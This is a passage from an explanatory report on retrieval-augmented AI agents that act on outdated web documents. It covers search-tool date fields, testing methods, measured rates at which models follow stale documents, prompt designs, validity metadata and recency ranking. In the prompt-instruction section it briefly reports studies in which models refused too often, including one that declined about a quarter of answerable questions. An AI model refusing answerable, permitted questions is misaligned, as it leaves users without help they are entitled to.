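| Anthropic web search | `page_age` | When the site was last updated |
| Anthropic web fetch | `retrieved_at` | When the tool retrieved the text |
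| OpenAI web search | None described | – |
| Google page reader | None; only success or error | – |
| xAI web search | None; only a citation | – |

Anthropic's example value for `page_age` is a calendar date, although the name suggests a number of days. Spring's *Record Class AnthropicWebSearchResult*, the documentation of a widely used Java library, describes the same field as the age of the page and notes that it can be empty. Software that sorts results by this field should not treat a missing date as recent. Neither description explains how the date is determined. If a new reply to a forum thread or a site redesign counts as an update, a rule from 2022 can carry a date from last week. The field also doesn't give the validity period, the dates between which the rule applies.

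Anthropic's separate fetch tool, which opens pages, returns a field called `retrieved_at`. An earlier English edition of Anthropic's guide defines it as the time when the tool retrieved the content, and warns that the tool keeps copies and may not deliver the latest version. Subtracting `retrieved_at` from the time of the question gives the age of the copy. If a customer writes at 14:00 and the field shows 03:00 on the same day, the agent is reading an 11-hour-old copy. Chen and colleagues compared the field with their own log and found that they agreed to within about a minute.

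A developer can also stop the fetch tool from using stored copies by setting `use_cache: false`, which requires tool version `web_fetch_20260309` or later, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the current Chinese edition of the guide. The guide advises doing this only when the user explicitly asks for the latest content or the source changes rapidly, because a new download takes longer. A refund policy does not change rapidly, but a few seconds' delay is worth accepting when an outdated copy might lead to a wrong payment of $180.

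The guide to OpenAI's search tool describes no field for a page's date or the time it was retrieved. It does describe a log that records separately whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for a phrase within one, and a field that lists every address the model consulted. The tool has live access to the internet by default, but a developer can restrict it to saved content with `external_web_access: false`. The equivalent setting in OpenAI's Agents API has the modes "live", "cached" and "disabled", and a developer should check that nobody has chosen "cached" to save time. Even with live access, the tool may not download every page anew. Chen and colleagues found half-hour-old copies in OpenAI's service, although most of their calls reached it through an intermediary.

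A citation doesn't show when a search tool retrieved a page, or even whether the tool could read it. In the homepage tests, xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer but reported being unable to read it in 46% of its answers. If a tool doesn't report a retrieval time, the builder can have ordinary software download the important pages and record the time.

An auditor also needs the text that the model read, which some logs do not show. Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content in its results, so the auditor can read each result's title and address, and the short extract in each citation, but not the rest of the text that the model received. The fetch tool returns ordinary text pages in readable form. On both tools, the `response_inclusion` setting can remove results from the response once the model's code has processed them, so it should stay at "full" for an agent that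 handles money.

### Testing the tool before relying on it

A builder can repeat the main measurements in a few days with one website and access to its server log. The agent should run with the same model, tool version and settings as in normal use.

1. Create several short test pages in plain HTML, each with two random codes in the visible text. Put a third code in a JSON-LD block to see whether the tool drops it.
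2. Ask the agent to open each page and quote its first code. Include the full address in the question, because Anthropic's fetch tool refuses addresses that have not already appeared in the conversation.
3. Replace all the codes and note the time. In a new conversation, ask for the second code after 10 minutes, and then after 1, 4, 12, 24 and 72 hours. Use a different page for each interval, because a question may itself refresh the stored copy.
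4. Each time, ask again with a random addition to the address, such as `?check=` and a number. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, this made OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services fetch the page anew. Don't use a marketing tag such as `utm_source`, since Anthropic's service ignored it.
5. Let another page return a server error to the first question, repair it, and ask again at the same intervals.
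6. To test the index and the snippets, add a distinctive sentence to a help page that search engines already know. Search for it every day and record when it first appears in the results.

For every question, the tester should save the time, the address, the answer, any date fields and whether the agent opened the page. The answer and the server log together then narrow down the fault.

| Code in the answer | New request in the server log | Likely explanation |
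|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | The model read the current page |
| New | No | An earlier request had already refreshed the copy |
| Old | No | The tool used a stored copy |
| Old | Yes | The tool fetched the new page but answered from the old copy |
| None | Yes | The tool dropped the text or could not read the format |
| None | No | The tool remembered an error or refused the address |

The test is worth repeating every few months and after any change of tool version, because one run proves little and its results go out of date. Anthropic's service changed how it handled "no-store" pages partway through the study, apparently without any change on the researchers' side.

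The longest delay in the test is roughly how long the agent may keep applying an old rule after the shop changes it. If wrong refunds cost the shop $18,000 a month, as in the earlier example, a one-day delay costs it about $600 each time it shortens the refund period. If the agent relies on the forum post, the shop loses the full $18,000 every month until someone notices. Stored copies are therefore a minor problem for a refund policy that changes every few years, and the shop gains more by keeping the agent away from outdated pages. For prices or stock levels that change daily, even an eleven-hour-old copy of the official page may be useless.

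The agent should also be set up to open pages. An instruction in the prompt may help, but the model can ignore it, so the software around the model should check the log before accepting an answer about a rule or a price. With OpenAI's tool, the software can look for an `open_page` entry. With Anthropic's, it can look for a fetch result that contains text and a recent `retrieved_at`. Anthropic's interface reports a successful request even when the fetch failed and puts the error inside the response, so the software has to read the result itself. If the agent hasn't opened any pages, the software can fetch the page, place it in the model's input and repeat the question after it.

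The check also has to specify which page the agent must open. In the refund case, the agent opened a forum post before it paid, and the post matched its snippet. The shop knows the address of the official policy, so its software should require a successful fetch of that page, rather than of any page from the results or from a list of allowed domains.

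## Measuring how readily the model follows an outdated document

Even a well-configured search tool will sometimes return an outdated page. Depending on the model, the agent may then follow the page, reject it or answer that it cannot tell. A builder can measure how often each happens by asking the same questions with and without an outdated document.

Ahmed and colleagues measured how readily models follow outdated documents using 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which an official answer has changed. They collected 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but newer guidance has withdrawn or narrowed that advice.

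Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the outdated answer and a short document supporting each answer. The researchers asked the model each question first without a document and then with the outdated one. A language model, GPT-4o, marked every answer as current, outdated or unclear. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

### The poisoning rate

The poisoning rate is the share of questions a model answers correctly unaided and gets wrong once shown an outdated document:

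**P = L / K**

The poisoning rate is L / K, where K is the number of questions the model answers correctly without the outdated document and L is the number of those it gets wrong with the document. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own and gets 24 of those 80 wrong when it sees the outdated documents, its poisoning rate is 24 / 80, or 30%.

The other 20 questions don't count because the model got them wrong before it saw any document. If it gets them wrong again, the document may not be the cause. Counting every wrong answer would give 44 out of 100, which mixes the model's own errors with those the documents caused.

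The poisoning rate therefore differs from the share of wrong answers a user would see. A weaker model that knows only 40 answers and loses 12 of them also has a rate of 30%, but it may give 72 wrong answers in total. Each model has its own set of K questions, so small differences between models mean little.

### How often models gave up a correct answer

In the mildest version of the test, the prompt contained one line with the year and the old recommendation, followed by the question, with no instruction to trust the line. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B still lost 30% of its correct answers (16 of 53), and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37% (19 of 51). Both are small models that anyone can download.

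The researchers then added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". The rates rose to 66% for Llama and 75% for Qwen. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

Without the instruction, labelling the old document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but Llama's only from 30% to 34%. With the instruction, the label made almost no further difference. An old page headed "latest policy" could therefore mislead some models more than others.

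The next table gives the poisoning rates in all four fields. The open models received both the label and the instruction. GPT-5.5, a commercial OpenAI model, probably did too, but the paper does not state which prompt that test used.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
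| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Platform policy is the closest of the four fields to a shop's refund rules. With the plain line and no instruction, Llama-3.1-8B lost 15% of its correct answers in that field and Qwen2.5-7B lost 41%. The instruction did less damage in the other three fields than in medicine, and sometimes helped. Across those three, adding it to the labelled document made 28 of Qwen's correct answers wrong and 12 of its wrong answers correct. For Llama, the counts were 23 and 6.

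To check whether any document would have confused the models, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones and kept the instruction. Six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, and none got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without a document. The models also corrected 97 to 100% of the answers they had got wrong unaided. A builder who tests an agent only with current documents will therefore see an almost perfect score and miss its tendency to follow outdated ones.

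Asking the model whether a document is outdated is not a reliable fix. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents "superseded", but it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers when it answered questions with those documents. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents "superseded", so its labels were of little use. Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered "uncertain" about the outdated documents and then usually followed them.

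Changing the model's internal computation didn't help much either. In both small models, the outdated document lowered the score of the current answer mainly in the later layers. Adding a correction to one of Qwen's layers to push it back towards the current answer fixed at most 2 of 14 medical answers, no more than random changes of the same size did.

### Why a more capable model can still be misled

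GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly without help. A single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The rates were much lower in the other fields (12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy), but those samples were small.

The poisoning rate only covers questions the model already knows the answer to, so knowing the answer isn't enough to protect it. The model also has to judge whether the document still applies, and act on that judgement. If its instructions tell it to follow the document, a model that is better at following instructions may do worse. Size had no consistent effect among the open models. The larger Llama model had a higher poisoning rate than the smaller one in medicine and law, but a lower one in software.

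An earlier experiment also found that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how readily it follows a wrong document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, after altering the answer in each question's document. GPT-4o, then the top model on a popular public ranking, adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time when it had known the right one, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

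ClashEval tested false documents rather than outdated ones, but two of its findings help explain why outdated documents are persuasive. Models followed a document less often when its claim was further from the truth and when they were more confident in their own answer. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but rejected one that gave 300 mg. An outdated rule is usually plausible because it was once true. For example, a model might question a refund window of 600 days but accept an outdated one of 60 days.

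More capable models seem somewhat less likely to adopt a false answer from a document. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one statement in a passage so that the passage supported a false answer, and told fifteen systems to treat the documents as the main source of truth. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer in about 20% of the cases it had answered correctly on its own, compared with about 38% for Llama-3-8B.

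On medical exam questions, GPT-5.6's rate was 21%, compared with the 89% that Ahmed and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5. The models and prompts differed, so the gap may have several causes. One likely cause is that the exam questions mostly concern settled knowledge, which makes a false statement easier to reject, whereas the outdated documents described real advice that had often changed recently. All twelve models that Ahmed and colleagues tested on both kinds of medical question were less accurate on recent changes than on long-established ones.

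### When the model does not know the current rule

A more basic limit is that the poisoning rate would probably leave out the refund case. A model probably can't state an ordinary shop's current refund rule without searching, so the question would not count towards K. The risk is that the forum post leads the model to give a confident wrong answer when it would otherwise have said it couldn't answer.

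*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how readily a model follows an outdated document. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and turned the factual changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. It tested three open models on 10,000 of those questions.

Without documents, Llama-3.1-70B declined to answer 62% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 29%. With an outdated passage and another passage that did not contain the answer, it gave a wrong answer to 83%. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers rose from 2% to 71%. The prompt included the current date and the date of each document, asked for an up-to-date answer, and told the model to reply "Unsure" if it was not sure.

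The test was hard because some of the outdated passages were only about a month old and contained no sign that the fact had changed. A careful person might have made the same mistake. The forum post in the refund case is more than four years old, so a careful model has more reason to doubt it, if it can see the date.

Ahmed and colleagues' documents were also simpler than real search results. Each was a one-line template without an author, replies or surrounding text. A real forum thread might contain a later reply that corrects the rule, or enough convincing detail to make the model trust it more. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low for real pages.

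ClashEval's main test showed the model one document at a time. Models do better when they see the current document alongside the outdated one. In HoH, Llama-3.1-70B's rate of wrong answers then fell from 83% to 10%. In one ClashEval comparison, even adding four documents chosen only for their similarity to the question reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer from 58% to 38%, but it also made both GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to use a correct document.

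*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 abandoned correct answers more often even when only one of three passages was wrong. The refund agent had less protection because the forum post and the blog post both gave the old rule.

None of these experiments involved asking the model to take a consequential action. A model might be more careful before paying $180 than before answering a question, or it might treat the payment as another routine step. The poisoning rate doesn't measure this, so multiplying it by the number of refund requests wouldn't give a valid estimate of losses.

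To run a version of the test that doesn't depend on what the model already knows, a shop could take 50 of its rules that have changed and give the model the old version of each, with the same instructions the live agent uses. If the model applies the old rule in 30 cases and declines to decide in 20, it follows the outdated document 60% of the time. The shop should repeat the test with the current versions, because a model that always declined would be useless but still score perfectly on the old versions.

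### The instruction to answer only from documents

Many developers tell the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, to stop it from making things up, as Cursor's support bot did about a login policy. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which requires the answer to be "strictly based on the following context".

Related instructions can work well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test in which three models were asked 100 questions without being given evidence, and should have declined to answer. Without an instruction to decline, all three answered every question. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62.

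Such instructions can also make a model refuse too often. In *PrismRAG* (2025), one version of a prompt reduced invented answers from 18.4% to 15.5% but raised the share of unanswered questions from 11.7% to 21.4%. The paper attributes the extra refusals to an explicit step telling the model to answer "I don't know". Some models are already overcautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 26% of questions even though the documents contained enough information.

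For outdated documents, the main problem is that "answer only from the documents" requires the model both to state no rule without a source and to follow the source even when there is reason to doubt it. The second requirement resembles the instruction that raised Llama's poisoning rate from 30% to 66%.

Zhou and colleagues tested this second demand separately by comparing two prompts and keeping everything else the same. The strict prompt told the model to use the documents as the main source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft prompt told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". On three sets of questions, the models adopted the false answer 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often under the strict prompt. Two rewordings of each prompt gave similar results.

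The strict prompt brought little benefit. With unaltered documents, each model group's average accuracy on one of the three sets differed by half a point or less between the prompts. In a separate test of 500 questions, the strict prompt made two small models abandon more of their correct answers, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, and did not clearly improve their results on the questions they had got wrong.

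But the soft prompt is also unsuitable for a refund agent. If the model remembers the 60-day rule from training, telling it to prefer its own knowledge could make it reject the current 30-day policy. The experiment would not have revealed this, because it used mostly settled facts. A better instruction would keep the demand for a source without telling the model to believe either the document or its memory. For the shop, it could read:

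> State a refund rule only if a page you have opened contains it. Apply the rule only if the page is on the shop's official policy site and shows that the rule is in force today. If you find no such page, do not issue a refund, and pass the request to a staff member.

None of these studies tested this combination. There is fairly good evidence for requiring a source, allowing the model to decline, and leaving out the command to believe the document. There is much weaker evidence that a model will reliably check whether a rule is still in force. The HoH prompt asked for up-to-date answers, but the models still followed most of the outdated passages. Ahmed and colleagues found that a date alone changed little, although larger models responded well when the text stated when the old rule had ended.

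A general warning about bad documents is worth including, but it won't stop most of the errors either. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested five open models with a prompt saying that the context might be misleading and that they should put factual correctness first. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B was right 92.8% of the time without documents but only 36.0% with misleading ones. When the documents were good, the warning did little harm, and accuracy was about the same as with an instruction to follow the documents strictly.

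Some methods work on the model's output instead of its instructions. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and kept the answer with the relatively higher confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly stuck to its own answer rose from 2% to 9%. Jin and colleagues adjusted the model's word choices as it wrote, which raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 36.0% to 89.4%. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities and rely on the model knowing the right answer, so they offer little protection for a shop's private rules.

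An instruction to trust the documents can also distort how a company grades its agent's answers. The grading prompt in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* requires the judge to assume the context is "absolutely correct". That is reasonable for finding invented claims, but the judge would then approve the refund on day 45 because the forum post supports it. To detect outdated answers, the judge needs the policy in force on the day of the decision.

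## Dating documents and marking when they stop applying

Checking a refund against the policy in force at the time requires knowing which policy that was. The publication date isn't enough to tell, because a rule from 2015 may still apply and a company may already have dropped one it published last month. The safest remedy is to write in each document when it applies. Otherwise, software has to guess from the document's age.

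### Five dates that are easy to confuse

A document can have up to five dates, each with a different meaning. The table lists them for two pages in the refund case, with some invented details.

| Date | Question it answers | Official policy | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | When did the author make the claim? | 18 May 2026 | March 2022 |
| Edited | When did somebody last change the text? | 2 September 2026 | Never |
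| Crawled | How old is the copy the agent reads? | 4 December 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| In force from | When did the rule begin to apply? | 1 June 2026 | Not stated |
| In force until | When does the rule stop applying? | No end date yet | Not stated |

Only the dates when the policy was in force directly affect whether the shop should pay. The edit date can mislead, because the employee who changed the policy page in September may only have corrected a phone number. A recent crawl date shows only that the copy is recent.

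Databases have long recorded when a fact holds separately from when somebody entered it, as Yadav notes in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026). An auditor needs both dates. Suppose the new policy takes effect on 1 June, but an employee doesn't add it to the agent's document store until 3 June. On 2 June, the agent tells a customer who bought something the day before to keep the goods. The advice was wrong under the new policy, but the agent could not have retrieved that policy yet, so the shop should fix its publishing process rather than the agent.

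### A record for each document

A company can keep these dates in a short record attached to each document. The old and new records for the shop's refund policy might look like this.

| Field | Old policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |
| In force from | 1 February 2021 | 1 June 2026 |
| In force until | 31 May 2026 | No end date yet |
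| Applies by | Date of purchase | Date of purchase |
| Replaced by | Policy of 1 June 2026 | – |
| Next review | – | 31 December 2026 |

The owner should be a role rather than a named person, because people leave. Wilson (2026), in *Content isn't static*, argues for clear ownership of government web pages now that many people read them through AI summaries. If the owner has not confirmed the rule by the review date, the software should warn the owner and stop treating the document as confirmed.

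The "applies by" field lets ordinary software choose the right version of the policy by comparing the purchase date with each version's validity period. A customer who bought something on 31 May 2026 could ask for a refund until 30 July under the 60-day rule. If the shop had deleted the old policy on 1 June, its agent would have refused valid claims for two months. The customer in the refund case bought the item in late October, so the 30-day policy applies.

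Someone also has to record which document replaces which, because software can't reliably work this out from the wording. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" contradicts the original sentence but changes its wording less than a paraphrase would. Yadav compared 98 pairs of statements using cosine similarity, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Statements that contradicted the original had an average similarity of 0.81 to it, and statements that restated it had 0.80.

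Yadav's system, MemStrata, therefore looks for statements about the same property of the same thing, such as a server's port number. When a new value arrives, the system closes the old record and links it to the new one. In four tests on changed software facts, a model using ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value in 15 to 40% of cases when it had to answer. MemStrata reduced this to between 0 and 3%. Yadav developed the product, and the tests used simple sentences with one value each. A refund policy with exceptions would be harder to process automatically, which is a reason to have its owner fill in the record.

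Marking a statement as outdated helps only if the search uses the mark. *StaleBench* tested Graphiti, a memory system for agents that marks old statements as invalid when new ones contradict them. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 superseded statements, but its default search didn't use the marks and put the current statement first for only 35% of questions. When the search ranked valid statements first, this rose to 83%, and a model using the results answered 89% of questions correctly, up from 59%. A builder can check for this fault by searching for a document the company has retired and seeing whether it still comes up.

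### Telling the model when a rule ended

Sometimes an expired document reaches the model anyway. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether stating the document's end date helps. They chose 50 of their knowledge reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. For each, they gave the model the same old document and question twice, changing only the question's supposed date. One date fell before the advice changed, when the old answer was correct, and the other fell after, when the current answer was correct.

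The basic prompt contained the dates of the document and the question. Two other versions also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the old answer while it was valid than after it expired. A model that always switched correctly would score 100.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
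|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the larger Qwen model switched correctly on 6 of the 50 questions and the larger Llama model on 7. When the prompt stated the end date, Qwen switched on all 50 whether the date was in a sentence or a table, and Llama switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The smaller models improved much less, so a builder who uses one should not rely on it to compare dates.

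Dates alone seem to work much better in *StaleBench*, where adding the year to each statement raised two models' accuracy from 56% and 61% to 96%. But those models usually received the old and current statements together and only had to pick the one with the later year. Ahmed and colleagues' models received a single old document, and its date didn't show that a newer rule existed. The refund agent has much the same problem when it opens only the forum post.

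Ahmed and colleagues also examined how the two larger models used the question's date. They copied the model's internal state at that date from the prompt where the old advice was valid into the one where it had expired. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by 23.1 logits (the raw scores a model gives possible outputs) in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama, about as much as changing the date itself. Copying the state at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models probably have no special mechanism for expired rules. The tests covered 20 questions per model, all of which the model had already handled correctly.

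The shop should write "Applies to purchases from 1 June 2026" next to the refund rule, in visible text that remains when a tool fetches the page. In its own systems, the shop can also have software remove expired documents before they reach the model.

### Ranking by age when no end date exists

Most web pages don't state an end date, so search software often uses age as a substitute. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, combines a document's similarity to the question with a bonus for recency:

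**score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 2^(−age / half-life)**

A brand-new document gets the full bonus of 0.3. The bonus halves with each half-life, so with a half-life of 12 months, a one-year-old document gets 0.15 and a two-year-old one gets 0.075. The scores for the three pages in the refund case, using invented similarities, are as follows.

| Page | Similarity | Age | 2^(−age / 12 months) | Score |
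|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.86 | 57 months | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Official policy | 0.78 | 6 months | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Blog post | 0.84 | 1 month | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Ranking by similarity alone would put the forum post first and the official policy last. The score ranks the policy above the forum post, but it ranks the blog post first. Changing the weights or the half-life can't correct this, because the blog post is both newer than the policy and more similar to the question.

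The half-life has more influence on whether the policy ranks above the forum post. The policy ranks higher with any half-life from about two and a half months to almost 14 years. Grofsky's default of 14 days suits the security logs it was meant for but is well below that range. With that default, almost none of the policy's bonus would remain after six months, and the forum post would score 0.60 to the policy's 0.55.

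A rule's score also falls with age, even while the rule remains in force. If the shop leaves its policy unchanged, the policy's bonus shrinks every month, and by the end of 2028 the forum post would rank above it again, even with the 12-month half-life. Counting a document's age from its last review avoids this, provided somebody actually checks the rule at each review.

Grofsky's results also depend heavily on the settings. In a collection of software vulnerability descriptions, ranking by similarity never brought the newest relevant item into the top ten, while the combined score did for 60% of queries. On 849,579 records of computer logons, the combined score always succeeded with a weight tuned to those records and never with the default weight. The software must also rescore enough candidates. If it rescored only the two most similar pages in the refund case, it would discard the official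 policy before considering its date.

### A trial of re-ranking by date

Ahmed and colleagues measured how much a similar score protects a model from outdated documents. For each question, their index held one current document and two outdated ones. Their re-ranker, a step that reorders retrieved documents before the model sees them, used this formula:

**score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession**

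Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about one rule replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate in all four comparisons. On legal questions, it fell from 64% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 61% for GPT-4o. On medical questions, it fell from 61% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62% to 53% for GPT-4o. These reductions of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points are useful, but the models still lost more than half of the answers they had known. An earlier, simpler test with correct dates had eliminated the errors, but the paper warns against treating that result as realistic.

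Without dates, the re-ranker lowered the rate by 1 to 4 points in three comparisons and raised it by about 1 point in the fourth, but none of these changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in all four fields, which was worse than ranking by similarity alone. A company that imports old files and stamps them all with the import date could therefore make its search results worse by turning on recency ranking.

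In the refund case, this formula gives the forum post a score of 0.43, the official policy 0.89 and the blog post 0.92. If the policy page stated that it replaced the shop's earlier refund rule, it would gain 0.1 and rank first. But the blogger could write a similar sentence, so the wording helps only if the software also checks who published the page.

Putting the current document first may not be enough if the outdated one stays in the model's input. In *StaleBench*, sorting the most similar statements by date put the current one first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. When the statements had no visible dates, sorting lowered one model's accuracy from 56% to 33% and raised the other's from 61% to 68%. With the year shown, they reached 96% and 94%. A builder who sorts by date should therefore also show the dates to the model or remove the old documents.

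### How fast different facts change

A half-life should reflect how long a kind of fact usually stays true. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers will probably change, from within an hour to never. For instance, the president of the United States usually changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold never changes.

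For 1,121 of the questions, how quickly the answer changed depended on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and stays the same between them. Similarly, if a shop extends its refund window every Christmas, the answer holds for most of the year and then changes twice within a few weeks. A validity period for the Christmas rule can capture this pattern, which a half-life can't.

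Language models are unreliable at estimating the speed. The best of the six models that Piryani and colleagues tested chose the right class for 52% of questions, although near misses were common. When the circumstances of a question changed, the same model gave the right class both before and after the change in only 15% of cases. The reference labels came from a language model, and human annotators agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample.

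A better method is to count past changes. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes fetching web pages again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days, and calculating half-lives from the changes. But live scoreboards and similar pages often blocked the researchers' software, so the group of pages that change within hours at first looked more stable than the group that changes within days.

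A company has better data about its own rules. If the shop has changed its refund window three times in 12 years, a version has lasted about four years on average. Assuming that a change is equally likely in any month, the half-life is 0.69 times the average, or about 2.8 years. That assumption is crude for policies, since companies tend to change them on planned dates. The same calculation might give a half-life of days for prices.

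*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) also gives each kind of fact its own shelf life, but multiplies similarity by freshness instead of adding them. In its medical example, information about a patient's treatment has a shelf life of 98 days, so a 10-day-old record keeps 90% of its score. Multiplication pushes the scores of very old pages close to zero, even if they match the question well. With a 12-month half-life, the forum post would score 0.03, the official policy 0.55 and the blog post 0.79, so the blog post would still rank first.

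### When an old rule has a new date

New posts often contain old information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, examined 52,177 answers that commenters had apparently described as obsolete. In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already obsolete when posted. The true share among all obsolete answers may be lower, because new answers probably attract more readers who can spot a mistake. The researchers searched for these comments by keyword, and a quarter of those they checked were false alarms.

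In a sample that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, authors or other users had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. Answers to questions about some subjects, for example Android and Node.js, were more likely to become obsolete, so one half-life for a whole forum would be too long for some topics and too short for others.

Software that treats the latest statement as the current one is especially prone to error when an old rule is repeated. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) gave a memory system the old value and then the new one for each of 130 changes from software projects. A model using the system answered 98.5% of questions about the current values correctly. After Yadav repeated the old statements word for word, accuracy fell to 10.8% because the system treated the repetitions as changes.

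Yadav then added a guard that stops a retired value from becoming current merely because it appears again. Accuracy returned to 97.7%, though the test used the same cases that had exposed the fault. In the refund case, the guard would reject the blog post's 60 days. But it would also reject a genuine return to the 60-day rule, because the sequence is 60, 30, 60 in both cases. No method can distinguish them using only the values and their order. Since the date of the last mention doesn't show whether the shop changed its rule, the software needs evidence that does, such as a new version of the official policy with its own start date.

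Altered dates can also mislead models. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions with a fixed set of documents for each. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated documents, without altering their text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. When outdated pages were the only distractors (documents that support a wrong answer), GPT-5.4-mini answered 64.6% of questions correctly. This fell to 43.1% with a mixture that also included irrelevant pages, invented claims and old pages with new dates. The test doesn't isolate how much of the drop came from the new dates, but a model that does well when the only distractors are outdated pages can still be easy to mislead with a mixture.

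A builder who uses a language model as a re-ranker can test it for this weakness with the method in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), which added an invented publication date to each of 100 ranked passages. The passage in last place was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below, so the best match appeared to come from 1926. If the re-ranker then moves the worst matches towards the top, it is giving too much weight to the dates.

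### Retiring old pages

The British government has found AI answers that draw on its own outdated pages. *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. The AI-written summary gave £40 by post or £13 online, but since 1 February 2026 the fees for incorporating a company have been £124 and £100. The main guidance page was correct, but the summary drew on a neglected page of the government's website, GOV.UK, that happened to mention charities. Few people would have come across that page, but it matched the narrow wording of the question.

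The Department for Business and Trade then looked for guidance pages that had no owner, no updates in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. It found 150, on a website that had 700,000 pages in February 2024. These criteria miss outdated pages that people still read, so those need a separate check.

The department considered putting a banner on the 150 pages to say they were out of date. Under GOV.UK's *Content retention and withdrawal archiving policy*, a withdrawn page stays online with a notice but disappears from the site's own search results. An outside search tool might still find it. In user research, the department had also seen people skip such banners, and it wanted to be sure AI tools would not pick up the pages, so it chose redirects. According to Orlo's *How to make sure your AI search results are accurate*, the redirects lead to an archived copy, a current GOV.UK page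 or the relevant legislation.

Orlo, which sells software to public bodies, adds that AI bots ignore banners entirely. The department's post does not report this, and Yadav's tests provide some evidence against it. Removing labels such as "[OUTDATED]" from the old statements lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval by up to 14 percentage points, so the model had evidently been using them. The greater danger is that the banner never reaches the model, because a snippet may leave it out, and software that splits a document into passages may keep it only with the first one. A company should therefore attach the end date to every passage in its document store.

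A redirect avoids this problem because the old address no longer shows the old text, although some AI services may keep using a stored copy for a while. The redirect should lead to the current rule if there is one. A reader asked under the department's post whether AI crawlers could read the National Archives copies, but there is no published reply. If they can, the old fees could reappear from there.

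If a page has no successor, the company can remove it. The company should keep a copy where staff can find it but the agent can't, because the old wording may be needed to settle a dispute. Under the GOV.UK policy, editors should update the existing page when guidance changes rather than create another. The current rule then stays at one address, with no outdated duplicate in search results.

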